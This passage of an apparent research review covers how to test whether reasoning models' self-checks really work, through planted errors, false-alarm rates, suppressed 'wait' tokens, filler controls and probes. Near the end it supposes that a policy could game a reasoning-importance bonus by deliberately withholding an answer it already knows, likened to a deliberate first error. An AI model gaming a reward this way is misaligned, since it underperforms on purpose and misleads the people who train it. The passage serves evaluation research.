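Even after this adjustment, the two studies' results differ on whether the extra work helps. The adjusted figures imply a loss of nearly four points, whereas Kang and colleagues found that the same model gained 2.9 points on the same benchmark. One possible reason is that Kang and colleagues scored the answer the model finally submitted, and a model can write a wrong second solution and still submit its first answer. The studies also split up the responses differently.

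Jiang, Dong and colleagues offer some evidence on why later solutions repair so little. They inserted prompts pointing out an early error into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, it made only superficial edits in 64.2% of cases and refused to correct the error in 31.1%, leaving real corrections in fewer than 5%.

The study adds science questions and larger distilled models to the evidence, but it does not test stronger models. The most capable model in either study is probably DeepSeek-R1-0528, the 685-billion-parameter model that Kang and colleagues already tested, and neither study includes a leading model from 2026. Testing stronger models would require harder problems or many more of them. R1-0528's first candidates were right on 95.2% of MATH-500, which leaves about 24 errors to repair. Each repair therefore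 changes the share of wrong answers repaired by about four percentage points.

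## Planting errors to see whether the check finds them

Strong models give few wrong answers, so counting the errors they fix reveals little about how well they check. A tester can instead plant errors in sound reasoning and watch what the model does next. Engineers have long tested computer systems similarly, by injecting faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which studies language models that use tools, notes that this tradition measures whether a system recovers, not whether it is aware of the fault. A tester can measure both recovery and awareness in a language model.

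The tester also knows where a planted error is. For this reason, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) planted one error in each text in a study of human readers and checked by hand that there were no others.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Collect responses in which the model reached the right answer, on problems that it solves almost every time. If it then fails, the planted error is the likely cause.
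2. Cut each response after a chosen step and make two copies. Insert one error into the first copy and leave the second unaltered.
3. Confirm that the inserted step is wrong and that following it leads to a wrong answer.
4. Have the model continue both copies, several times each.
5. Score three results separately on the altered copy: whether the model identifies the error (detection), whether it replaces the faulty step with a correct one (correction), and whether its final answer is right. On the unaltered copy, count how often it claims to find an error that isn't there (a false alarm).

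Suppose the tester inserts "17 × 4 = 58" into a solution of 17 × 24.

| What the model writes next | Detection | Correction | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 4 is 68, not 58", then 408 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "17 × 4 looks wrong", then 398 | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing about the error, then 398 | No | No | No |
| Nothing about the error, then 408 | No | No | Yes |

A tester who scores only the final answer can't tell a written correction from an unexplained right answer. The tester should also count an error as detected only if the model identifies the planted mistake, not if it writes "wait" and then questions a different step.

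### Why detection needs a false-alarm rate

Suppose model A flags 60% of planted errors and 30% of clean steps, while model B flags 90% of planted errors and 75% of clean steps. Model B catches more errors, but mainly because it flags most steps, whether or not they contain errors.

The measure d′ (d-prime) shows how well a model tells faulty steps from sound ones, regardless of how readily it flags steps. Imagine that the model gives each step a suspicion score and flags those above a cutoff. The scores of sound steps form one bell curve and the scores of faulty steps form another. d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and a flag carries no information. Lowering the cutoff makes the model flag more steps of both kinds, but it doesn't move the curves, so d′ stays the same.

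The formula is

d′ = z(share of planted errors flagged) − z(share of clean steps flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, and a share of 84% becomes about 1.

| Model | Planted errors flagged | Clean steps flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (z = 0.253) | 30% (z = −0.524) | 0.78 |
| B | 90% (z = 1.282) | 75% (z = 0.674) | 0.61 |

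Model A is better at telling planted errors from clean steps. With its cutoff raised so that it flagged only 30% of clean steps, model B would catch about 53% of planted errors, compared with model A's 60%.

Balanced accuracy ranks the two models the same way, at 65% and 57.5%, but it changes with the cutoff. If model A became as quick to flag as model B, its balanced accuracy would drop to 59% while its d′ stayed at 0.78. But d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and it becomes infinite when either rate is 0% or 100%, so the tester needs enough clean copies to observe some false alarms.

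False alarms matter even more in ordinary use, where errors are rarer than in the test. If 2 steps in 100 are wrong, model A will flag on average 1.2 wrong steps and 29.4 correct ones.

Reasoning models express doubt about sound work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open models. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in unaltered reasoning that led to right answers, and the share rose after the researchers inserted a correct step by another model. In one example, the model responded with "Wait, actually, that's correct". A tester who counted each "wait" as a detected error would count this one, although the step was correct.

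### Which error to plant, and where

Different errors require different checks. A model can catch an arithmetic slip by redoing one calculation, but it has to reread the question to catch a wrong premise, such as working on 17 × 42 instead of 17 × 24. An omitted step leaves nothing in the text that looks wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to look for errors in reasoning about images. Omissions were the hardest type for every model, and the models' verdicts on them also varied when the researchers repeated the question. A single detection rate for a mixture of errors therefore depends heavily on how many of each type the tester planted.

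The tester can also alter the reasoning and the final answer separately. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) does this to test a model that judges mathematical solutions. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the right answer, so a judge that checks only the answer will still accept the solution. Another edit replaces the right value with the same wrong number throughout the solution, so that the reasoning supports the wrong answer. If the judge accepts this version more often than one with only the final answer changed, the agreement between reasoning and answer has influenced its judgment. The same edits would work for a model judging its own solutions.

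Changes made early in a model's reasoning also did more harm than late ones in a study by Von Recum and colleagues. They took 600 mathematics problems that all of their models had solved and changed the reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. The seven kinds of change included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and a passage from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own reasoning eight times and passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer. The models passed in most cases, though the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

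One likely reason is that a model has often found the answer by the time it is 90% of the way through. A late error contradicts results already in the text, so the model can ignore it without checking anything. Early errors are therefore the harder test, and a tester should report results for each position separately.

### Whose writing the error is in

In these experiments, a second model usually writes the error, so the planted step may differ from the surrounding text in style as well as in correctness. If the model being tested objects, it may be reacting to the style rather than the error. Experimenters can control for this by adding a third copy of the text in which the second model writes a correct step.

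In an experiment by von Recum and colleagues, the same outside model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote both the correct and the wrong steps. Eight of the nine models lengthened their reasoning more after a wrong step (16% on average) than after a correct one (6%), so they were responding at least partly to the error. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as before in both cases. Without the correct steps as a control, its long response to wrong steps would have looked like unusually careful checking.

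Rewriting all the reasoning up to the cut while keeping its meaning had the opposite effect. The share of sentences expressing doubt afterwards fell to about 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt are central to recovery. They may be right, but the rewriting had other effects too, such as shortening most models' reasoning.

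A model may also treat an error differently depending on who appears to have written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the model's own response or in the user's message. The 14 models tested do not write long deliberations before answering. The figures below show how often, on average, they reached the right answer.

| Source of the error | Error in the model's response | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's response, then "Wait" |
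|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Mistakes written into grade-school solutions | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Real mistakes from other models' solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

It averaged 64.5%. For most of these errors, then, the models had the knowledge to find the right answer but did not use it.

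However, the comparison changes the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new response and can solve the problem from scratch, whereas it can just stop if the error is at the end of its own response. Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate the effects of authorship and position.

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own responses than with errors in the user's message. Tsui attributes this to training data that contain many corrections. To test this, he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such reasoning examples, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy with errors in its own response rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, which accounts for most of the reduction. The rest came from a drop in its accuracy with errors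 in the user's message, from 65.2% to 55.6%.

### Telling the model to check

After planting an error, a tester can either prompt the model to check its work or let it continue without comment. A prompted test measures whether the model can find the error once it looks. An unprompted test measures whether it starts a check by itself, which a verification reward is usually meant to teach.

The large effect of "Wait" in Tsui's experiment suggests that his models often failed to start a check they were able to carry out. But every answer in that experiment was wrong, so adding "Wait" could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. A tester would have to add it to correct responses as well to measure how often that happens.

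Adding "Wait" after a wrong step helped reasoning models much less. When von Recum and colleagues tried this in logic problems, the pass rate rose by less than one percentage point at every position, because the models already recovered from most wrong steps. But after an early switch to an unrelated topic, "Wait" raised the pass rate by 20.5 points.

The prompt also affects experiments on how checking develops. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested 40 saved versions of the OLMo-2 models from different points in pre-training. This is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. They used other models to write errors into correct solutions in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, then added "Wait," and let each version continue.

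Accuracy on the altered problems rose steadily with the amount of training. The model recovered at least once in 231 of 240 combinations of model version and test set, but that standard is very easy to meet, since the largest test sets contained thousands of questions. The steady rise is more useful because it shows that models can begin to recover from errors before any reinforcement learning.

Shah and colleagues also compared three endings for the flawed solutions to grade-school problems: no prompt, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after "Wait," closely followed this formula:

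accuracy = e × (accuracy after "I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (accuracy with no prompt and no mention of an error)

Here e is the share of responses to "Wait," in which the model acknowledged an error. For example, if e were 40% and the two accuracies were 60% and 20%, accuracy after "Wait," would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. So a model that acknowledged an error did about as well as one told there was an error.

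The result links acknowledging an error to correcting it, but it doesn't show that the models could tell flawed solutions from sound ones. The ending "I made a mistake" tells the model that the solution is wrong, so it tests only whether the model can correct the error. And a model trained on more text may just have learned that "Wait," usually precedes an admission of error. Adding "Wait," to the end of correct solutions would measure how often the model admits to an error when there isn't one.

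### Recovery that never mentions the error

If a model reaches the right answer without mentioning the planted error, it may have corrected the error silently, solved the problem again or remembered the answer. Shah and colleagues count all such cases as "implicit reflection". Their count also includes some written corrections, because the program that looked for acknowledgments of error missed 24% to 39% of them when tested against human labels.

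*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* found that R1 models usually recovered from planted arithmetic errors without correcting them in writing. The paper tried to rule out other explanations for this silent recovery, which continued on newly written problems that the models could not have memorized. It also continued when the experimenters hid the question, and when they made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Hiding the question makes it harder to solve the problem again, though the remaining reasoning may contain enough of the problem to do so.

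Qwen3-4B, tested in the same experiment, behaved very differently from the R1 models. It corrected its reasoning in writing in 42.7% of grade-school problems and 81.9% of harder MATH problems, and recovered silently in 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively. Scoring only the final answers would hide most of this difference.

Whether silent recovery counts as success depends on what the test is for. A user who only wants right answers has no reason to object to it. But someone who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer would find an uncorrected mistake followed by a right answer. A designer who rewarded written checks should not count a silent recovery as a detection.

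### Testing a model trained to verify

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to verification rewards. They collected Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to 1,545 problems from several benchmarks, then used GPT-4.1 to rewrite them as partial solutions of varying length and insert mistakes. Three models continued from these partial solutions: the base model, a model trained only on outcomes, and a model trained only to judge its own solutions.

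The verdict-trained model reached the right answer significantly more often than the other two, while the model trained only on outcomes improved only marginally on the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on verdicts makes a model better at detecting and correcting errors as it reasons.

The result supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The test scored only the final answers, so some successes may have come from solving the problem again instead of finding the mistake. Better problem-solving in general is a less likely explanation, because the two trained models had similar average accuracy on ordinary problems.

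The style of the partial solutions may also have favored one model. After outcome-only training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote responses almost four times as long as its verdict-trained counterpart did. GPT-4.1's partial solutions may have differed more from the outcome-trained model's usual way of working than from the verdict-trained model's, and von Recum and colleagues found that a change of wording alone can lower accuracy. The missing control is to have GPT-4.1 rewrite the same solutions without adding mistakes. If the verdict-trained model's lead were just as large on those, the planted errors would not explain it.

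The control would also reveal false alarms. A verdict-trained model might do well on flawed solutions because it treats every solution as probably wrong. That habit would lower its accuracy on correct solutions, or at least make it use more tokens.

### Are planted errors like the model's own?

The main objection to this method is that planted errors may be easy for a model to spot because it would rarely make them itself. If a model almost always computes 17 × 4 correctly, it will assign "58" a low probability. A natural error was probable enough for the model to write, and the misunderstanding that caused it may also cause the model to approve it. Kumar and colleagues found a related problem in training, where a model became better at correcting another model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

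Tsui also tested models on their own wrong solutions, which he presented as part of a user's message. The figures measure how often each model then reached the right answer.

| Model | Mistakes written into grade-school solutions | Other models' real mistakes | The model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 57.6% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 18.1% | 9.9% |

Both models did far worse on their own mistakes. Some of the difference arises because a model's own mistakes occur on problems it found hard. Without the two sets of competition problems, the rates on their own mistakes rise to only about 12%.

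Tsui argues for planting errors because, when a model fails to correct a natural error, we can't tell whether it missed the mistake or doesn't know how to solve the problem. Models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of natural errors across his tests, and he treats this as the minimum share they had the knowledge to catch. But a fresh attempt can also succeed by luck, so this minimum needs to be compared with how often models succeed when they answer again from scratch.

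Shah and colleagues also ran their test on the models' own errors. The next table gives the correlation with the logarithm of training compute, averaged here over the six test sets. A value near 1 means a steady rise with more training, and a value near 0 means no consistent trend.

| Errors | Share of responses that acknowledge an error | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.73 | 0.76 |
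| The model's own | 0.72 | 0.36 |

With more training, the models acknowledged both planted errors and their own more often, but their accuracy rose much less steadily on their own errors. A tester who relied on planted errors might expect corrections to increase as much as acknowledgments. However, the team used only questions that every version of a given size had answered wrongly, which made improvement especially hard.

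Silent recovery also becomes rare when the model makes the error itself. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, the R1 models' reasoning sometimes reached a wrong result on grade-school problems with no error planted. The final answer was then right in only about 7% to 11% of cases, far less often than after a planted error. The paper's own figures are lower, at 1.9% or less, because they are shares of all problems, including those where the reasoning was right.

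The models may still contain information about their natural errors that their verdicts leave out. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning was right. Given one right and one wrong piece of reasoning, the classifier scored the right one higher 95% of the time. Yet the models' stated confidence was almost the same for wrong reasoning (4.55 out of 5) as for right reasoning (4.87). The classifier reached 79% after the first step, when many of the errors had probably not happened yet, so it may have been detecting difficult questions as well as mistakes. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors.

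These results suggest using both kinds of test. Planted errors allow a fair comparison between models, because every model can be tested on the same mistakes in problems it can solve. But results on planted errors probably overstate how many natural errors the models would catch.

A compromise is to use the model's own wrong attempts at questions it usually gets right. If it solves a question in six of eight attempts, the two failures contain natural errors. To locate an error, the tester can cut off the failed attempt after each step and sample several continuations from that point. A sharp drop in the success rate suggests that the last step before the cut was the mistake. The tester can cut the six successful attempts at similar points and use them as the clean copies for measuring false alarms. This method leaves out errors that the model makes every time, which its check is probably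 least likely to catch.

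## Removing or altering the check to see whether the answer depends on it

A model can detect a planted error and still give the wrong answer. To find out whether the answer depends on the check's verdict, a tester has to change the check and see whether the answer changes.

### Three ways to intervene

Suppose a model drafts 408 as the answer to 17 × 24, writes "Let me verify: 340 + 68 = 408, so that is right", and then gives its final answer.

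The tester removes the check by cutting the response just before "Let me verify", stopping the model from starting a check there, and letting it finish. The change in accuracy over many problems, with several continuations of each, shows how much the checks were adding.

To reverse the verdict, the tester changes "right" to "wrong", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the answer depends on the verdict, the model should now rework the problem. The tester should also change the calculation, for example to "340 + 68 = 418, so 408 is wrong". Otherwise, the model may keep 408 because the unchanged calculation still supports it. A model that redoes the sum and rejects the false verdict is still checking, so the tester has to read the continuation as well as the answer. Any edit can disturb a response, so the tester should also reword the verdict in a control copy without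 changing its meaning.

To read the answer early, the tester stops the model just before the check, adds words such as "The final result is", and records the probability of each answer. The tester repeats this just after the check. If the probabilities barely differ, the check did not change the answer. Probing, a related technique, trains a small classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal activity, without interrupting the response.

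### Blocking the word "wait"

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied self-affirming reflections, which merely affirm earlier reasoning, usually after correct steps. They used a 72-billion-parameter model to identify these reflections in solutions to 500 mathematics problems, and its labels were correct for 80.6% of a hand-labeled sample. The model that wrote the solutions gave opening words such as "Wait" a lower probability when they began a self-affirming reflection than when they began another kind. When the team sampled again from the same point, the model sometimes continued the solution without reflecting.

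The team used this difference to remove the reflections. Whenever a model gave "wait" a probability below a threshold, the software set it to zero, so the model had to continue with another word. The table shows the average accuracy of five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, calculated from the paper's results.

| Test | Nothing blocked | "Wait" blocked below 0.7 | "Wait" blocked below 0.9 |
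|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 62.3% | 61.7% | 59.4% |

On grade-school problems, the models did equally well without these words. On AIME, the hardest test, the higher threshold lowered scores by 2.9 points on average, and each model lost between 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Liu, Shen and colleagues emphasize that responses became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. Those figures come from a different threshold for each model, apparently picked from the same test results, and they are averaged over all four tests, which hides most of the loss on AIME. Blocking "wait" is also an imprecise way to remove checks. It removes some useful reflections, and a model can still start a check with "Let me double-check".

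The team also blocked unlikely "wait" tokens during reinforcement learning that favored short correct answers. When they blocked them in a quarter of the sampled responses, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 65.7% on three tests, compared with 66.6% without blocking, and its responses were 16% shorter. When they blocked them in every response, accuracy fell to 62.3%.

### Rechecking and rethinking

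When Kang and colleagues stopped responses at the first answer, they removed every kind of reflection at once. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate rechecks, which verify a result the model already has, from rethinks, in which the model changes its approach. They used GPT-5 to label reflections in mathematics responses and found that between 40% and 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflective steps were rechecks, depending on the benchmark. About 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

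The team then suppressed rechecks and left rethinks alone. When a small classifier detected a sentence that began a recheck, the software inserted "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." A selective version first looked up the 30 most similar cases in a pool of 10,000 earlier rechecks, and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had revealed no error. The table shows changes in accuracy, averaged here over the three models tested.

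| Test | Every recheck suppressed | Only rechecks that seemed unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −1.7 points | +1.3 points |
| AIME 2025 | −3.1 points | −1.2 points |
| AMC 2023 | −1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| MATH-500 | −1.8 points | +0.2 points |
| OlympiadBench | −1.1 points | 0.0 points |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test, so the few rechecks that found errors seem to have been worthwhile, even though most changed nothing. Selective suppression avoided most of the loss and still shortened responses by about 8% to 9%, compared with 11% to 13% for full suppression. Full suppression lowered accuracy about as much on MATH-500 as on the harder AIME 2024, so the value of a recheck does not depend only on difficulty.

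The inserted sentence removes the check and also states that the result is sound, even when the result is wrong. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from this false assurance rather than from the missing check. The wording mattered, because the model often kept trying to check again after the weaker "No need to check".

Both methods also push the model into text it would probably not have written. If "wait" had a probability of 85%, blocking it forces the model to choose among continuations with a combined probability of 15%. A drop in accuracy might then come from the disruption rather than the missing check. To measure the effect of disruption, a tester can make similar interruptions where no check is starting, for example by blocking an equally likely word or inserting a neutral sentence of the same length.

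### What a bigger loss on hard problems would mean

Suppose a tester removes the checks from a model's responses to 500 easy and 500 hard problems. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Problems | Accuracy with checks | Accuracy without checks | Loss | Share of errors the checks had prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 94% | 1 point | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Hard | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 8 of 58 (14%) |

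Without its checks, the model gets 6% of the easy problems wrong and 58% of the hard ones. The checks prevent about the same share of errors in both groups, but they raise accuracy by fewer percentage points on easy problems because there are fewer errors to prevent. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that the model only pretends to check its work on easy problems.

The one-point loss is also only five problems, which could easily be chance. A loss of forty problems would be much harder to explain by chance. It would show that removing the check hurt the model on hard problems, but not why. The model might have lost a useful verdict or some extra computation, or the removal might have disrupted its reasoning.

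### Telling an unneeded check from an empty one

If the draft is right, removing the check changes nothing, whether the check works or not. A tester can separate the two cases by spoiling the draft and leaving the check in place. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* does this for every step in a response. It adds small random amounts to the numbers in the text, asks for the answer immediately after the step, and records the probability of the model's original answer. It measures two effects:

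- With the earlier steps intact, how much does altering this step change that probability?
- With the earlier steps altered, how much does it matter whether this step is intact?

The step's score is the average size of the two effects. In the 17 × 24 example, a check that recomputes 408 doesn't change the answer when the draft already contains 408, so the first effect is zero. The tester then changes the draft to 398. If the probability of 408 is now 90% with the check intact and 10% with it altered, the second effect is 0.80 and the score is 0.40. An empty check scores about zero because the model answers 398 whether or not the check is altered.

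On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. But most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, so checks are not the only steps with little influence.

In some cases, a low-scoring check was correct, but the model still followed its altered earlier steps to a wrong answer. Changing the model's internal activity by adding a pattern taken from influential steps corrected the answer in at most about 51% of these cases.

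These scores can miss working checks. Because the test makes the model answer immediately after each step, it misses a check whose "wrong" verdict would have led to a successful new attempt several steps later. It also changes only numbers, so it leaves verdicts such as "that is right" unchanged. Reversing the verdict and letting the model finish its response would cover both cases.

### First guesses and later doubts

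Models often have an answer before they write any reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made models answer immediately, 64 times per question, and compared these guesses with the answers the models reached by reasoning. The guesses were poor on hard problems. DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right on 3.3% of AIME 2024 questions, while its reasoned answers were right on 76.7%.

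The guesses still seemed to affect how much the models reflected. In the main results, responses were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses differed more from the final answer. Dang and colleagues suggest that a model keeps rechecking a sound answer because that answer conflicts with its first guess. To test this, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter R1 model reached its first answer, then let the model continue from its reasoning so far.

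| Test | Accuracy: question kept → deleted | Cut in reasoning after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, in English | 93.8% → 93.2% | 31% |
| Counting letters, in Chinese | 73.4% → 72.9% | 36% |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 27.2% → 29.3% | 33% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% → 66.7% | 54% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% → 46.7% | 34% |

The AIME gains are one and three more correct answers out of 30, and the team attributes the gains on complex tasks largely to responses no longer getting stuck in repetition. Much of the reasoning after the first answer therefore seems to have been unnecessary. But without the question, the model also can't check whether it misread the question, so the experiment cannot show that such checks are useless in general.

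The team also planted guesses by fine-tuning the model on 50 statements of a wrong answer to one letter-counting question. They then asked it that question, and repeated the process for 500 questions. Its responses were longer than those of a model trained on wrong answers to other questions (455 tokens versus 356), and its accuracy was lower (83.4% versus 89.5%). The model reflected more but did not always correct the planted guess. Planting right answers shortened responses from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

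### How training changes the role of reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used early answers to follow models through outcome-only training. They cut the reasoning after each token and asked how probable the model's final answer already was. Their measure is

causal importance = average over all cuts *k* of JS(p_k, p_T)

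Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first *k* tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after all of them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when the two match. A rise from 5% to 95% gives 0.71 bits, while a rise from 90% to 95% gives less than 0.01 bits. A low average means the model could have given the same answer with little or no reasoning.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also measured whether another model, reading the reasoning, reached the same answer with and without the question. They then trained a second copy to answer without reasoning. The reasoning model finished about 5 points behind this copy on tasks where both measures ended low, and 18 points ahead on the other tasks. This comparison makes the result more convincing because it does not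 depend on interrupting a response. The tasks were narrow and the models had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Fine-tuning on 64 worked examples before reinforcement learning raised causal importance from close to zero to about 0.4 on eight tasks. Adding causal importance to the outcome reward also raised it and left accuracy about the same.

That second remedy has a weakness that Yu and colleagues do not test. The bonus grows when the model's early answers get worse, so a policy could increase it by withholding an answer it could already give. This resembles the deliberate first error that SCoRe's bonus could encourage, and steady final accuracy would not reveal this behavior. The bonus also credits reasoning in general, so measuring a single check would require comparing the answer's probability just before and just after it.

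### Probing larger models

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two much larger models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It compared probes and forced early answers with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and reported whether it had reached a final answer.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probes could often predict the final answer at the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the monitor improved together. For R1, a score for how differently they improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two tests differed less for GPT-OSS, with scores of 0.435 and 0.227.

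Boppana and colleagues also counted moments when R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization on MMLU. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. They conclude that such moments reflect real uncertainty and occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. The figures support a weaker link than that, because the moments were still nearly half as common in responses where the probe stayed confident.

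The timing is also unclear. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, which suggests that the model's answer had already changed before the reconsideration appeared in the text. In GPT-OSS, the text tended to come first. These patterns changed when the team adjusted how they defined a shift and how many steps they looked ahead.

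A model can make a decision before it writes the reasoning that appears to lead to it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict whether it would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the model's behavior reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and its reasoning often justified the new choice.

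Probes can also mislead, because just before a model writes "408", its internal activity has to contain what it needs to write "408", whether or not that will be its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe read the final answer with chance accuracy sixteen tokens before it appeared in the conclusion and with 0.857 accuracy one token before. Before intermediate candidates, the probe mostly identified the candidate about to appear, although the paper also found a model and task where it mostly identified the final answer. A tester should therefore take readings well before the model restates its answer.

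A model can be 95% confident that the answer is 408 and still change it if the check gives a different result. So even a reliable measurement showing that the model has settled on an answer doesn't prove that the next check can't affect it. Only altering the draft or the check can show whether the model would change its answer.

### Filler text of the same length

A check may help only because it is long, since each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the token's content. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by replacing a model's reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning sampled for the question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that such filler can improve accuracy on certain problems whose parts a model can compute in parallel.

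In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), adding filler tokens between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. Filler before the question did not help, which suggests that the models used the extra tokens to work on the problem.

To control for this, a tester replaces each check with filler that has the same number of tokens, then lets the model finish. In the invented example, accuracy on the hard problems was 50% with checks and 42% without. If accuracy with filler is 48%, extra computation could account for six of the eight points, leaving two for the content of the checks. If accuracy stays at 42%, the content probably mattered, but it's also possible that the model can't use the filler for computation or that the filler disrupts it. *Reading Between the Dots* found that the models it tested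 were sensitive to disruptive filler.

A tester should therefore try several fillers, including a check of the same length from an unrelated problem, which looks more like the model's usual writing. Asking the model for a longer or shorter response is a poor substitute. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out that such prompts change what the model writes as well as how much, so they cannot isolate the effect of length.

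## Comparing verification rewards with training on final answers alone

A verification reward requires extra computation and gives the policy something new to exploit, so it is worth adding only if the model learns more with it than from an outcome reward alone. Some models trained only on outcomes already write checks of their answers, and researchers have argued since early 2025 about whether that training taught them to do so.

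### The "aha moment" dispute

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's ability to reconsider what it had written, the "aha moment", emerged during training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* quotes a similar claim about reflection in general. If outcome rewards create this ability, a designer may not need to reward it separately.

Within weeks of R1-Zero's release in January 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* that models showed reflection before any reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH questions to base models, which have learned only to predict text, and sampled eight responses to each question. The Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math models all wrote phrases that suggested self-reflection, and only the Llama 3 models did not. The team did not count "wait" because the word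 does not always signal reflection.

Liu, Chen and colleagues call these reflections superficial because they did not reliably lead to correct answers. But a wrong final answer is weak evidence that the check was empty, because a model can correctly reject its answer and then fail to find a better one.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in answer to MATH questions. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. Hard questions may prompt more reflection as well as more errors, so this doesn't show that the reflections were useless. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found a similar difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, which sometimes reflected before any further training but far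 less often than a version trained on R1's output.

### What outcome-only training does to checking

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through 120 models and training stages. Eighteen of the models were trained on outcomes alone, starting from base models that almost never used the word. Their accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 still used "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens.

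| Model | Training stage | MATH-500: before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Outcome-only | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcome-only | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B (the exception) | Outcome-only | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
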